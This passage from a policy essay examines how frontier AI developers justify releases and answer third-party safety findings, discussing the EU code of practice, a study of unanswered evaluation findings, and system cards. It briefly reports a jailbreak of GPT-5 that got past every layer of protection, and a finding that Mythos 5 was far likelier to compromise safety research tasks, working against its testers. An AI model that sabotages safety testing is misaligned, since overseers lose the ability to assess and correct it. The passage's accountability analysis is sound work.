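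Published frameworks do not yet make up for the missing records. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments in 12 developers' frameworks make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept those commitments. Developers could do much better just by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54% in their assessment, triple the median.

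### The EU's duty to give reasons

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, comes closest to requiring Part B. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories agree to give the EU AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, with a section on the reasons for proceeding. It has to contain:

- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
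- the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company made the decision, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced it

The requirement to say when the justification would fail is especially useful because the company commits to reconsidering its decision under those conditions before it knows what will go wrong. The code could also require the company to reply to each finding. Otherwise, a company can honestly write that outside evaluators informed its decision and not reveal that it ignored their most serious warning.

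The code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models (CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains the timing). The AI Office normally receives the full report. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is necessary under the code, so outsiders still depend on the Office to notice a bad reason in the report.

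Some of the information needed to give such reasons already exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though its approach to harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

### Do findings change what companies do?

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings and searched for public responses.

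| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

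A company counted as having responded only if it documented a specific mitigation, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Governments did little better. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may overstate how many warnings companies ignored, because security teams often fix a weakness without announcing who found it, and the study would count that as no response. But companies would have to have quietly fixed 65 of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, or 42%, just to bring the true response rate up to half. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they did, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to hold them to account.

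Under this definition, a finding would also count as unmitigated if a company publicly explained that the attack was too expensive to worry about. This is a fair way to measure whether evaluations lead to fixes, but doing nothing is sometimes the right decision. Future studies should count explained refusals separately from cases where the company gave no explanation.

Published reports may also omit some of the most influential findings, because evaluators often tell a developer about a weakness privately before release. The UK AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had given the institute access to prototype safeguards and to details of its monitoring that attackers would not have. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the institute had found several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). OpenAI's monitoring flagged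 the resulting answers, but one jailbreak got past every layer of protection.

OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the card. The institute's finding had led to a fix, but OpenAI chose to release the model before the fix was complete, explaining that anyone developing the attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. Giving a reason is better than giving none, but this is OpenAI's own account of another organisation's work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) treats this as a question of independence, and notes where a company has summarised an evaluator's key findings itself. In a two-part record, the British institute would have written and signed the finding.

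### How failure shows

Unanswered findings are the easiest failure to spot if the findings are numbered. Otherwise, a company can bury one in a long document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, gives an example. The UK institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic published this result, but Simula's researchers complain that it appeared inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable problems in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

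An override is acceptable if the decision-maker explains it. Executives may know about a benefit or a safeguard that the assessors did not consider. It becomes a problem when a company departs from its assessors' advice, or from its own threshold, and nobody can find out why. A long record with no overrides should also make readers suspicious, because the assessors may have learned to recommend whatever the executives want.

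Critics can test a decision when it is recorded with good reasons. In September, Anthropic gave two reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research: AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. When METR later estimated that pace from the inside, readers could see that the new evidence weakened the first reason but did not affect the second.

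Late assessments are harder to detect. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google may well have finished its safety tests before the release, but readers could not confirm this from the card. The EU's code sensibly allows a company acting in good faith to deliver its full report up to 15 business days after release, but the company must immediately give the AI Office its reasons for proceeding.

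Testing after release is useful as long as the decision to release did not depend on it. To check this, a board or regulator can compare the date the assessors signed with the date the company committed to the launch. The company may have committed well before the release, for example when it booked the event and briefed its customers.
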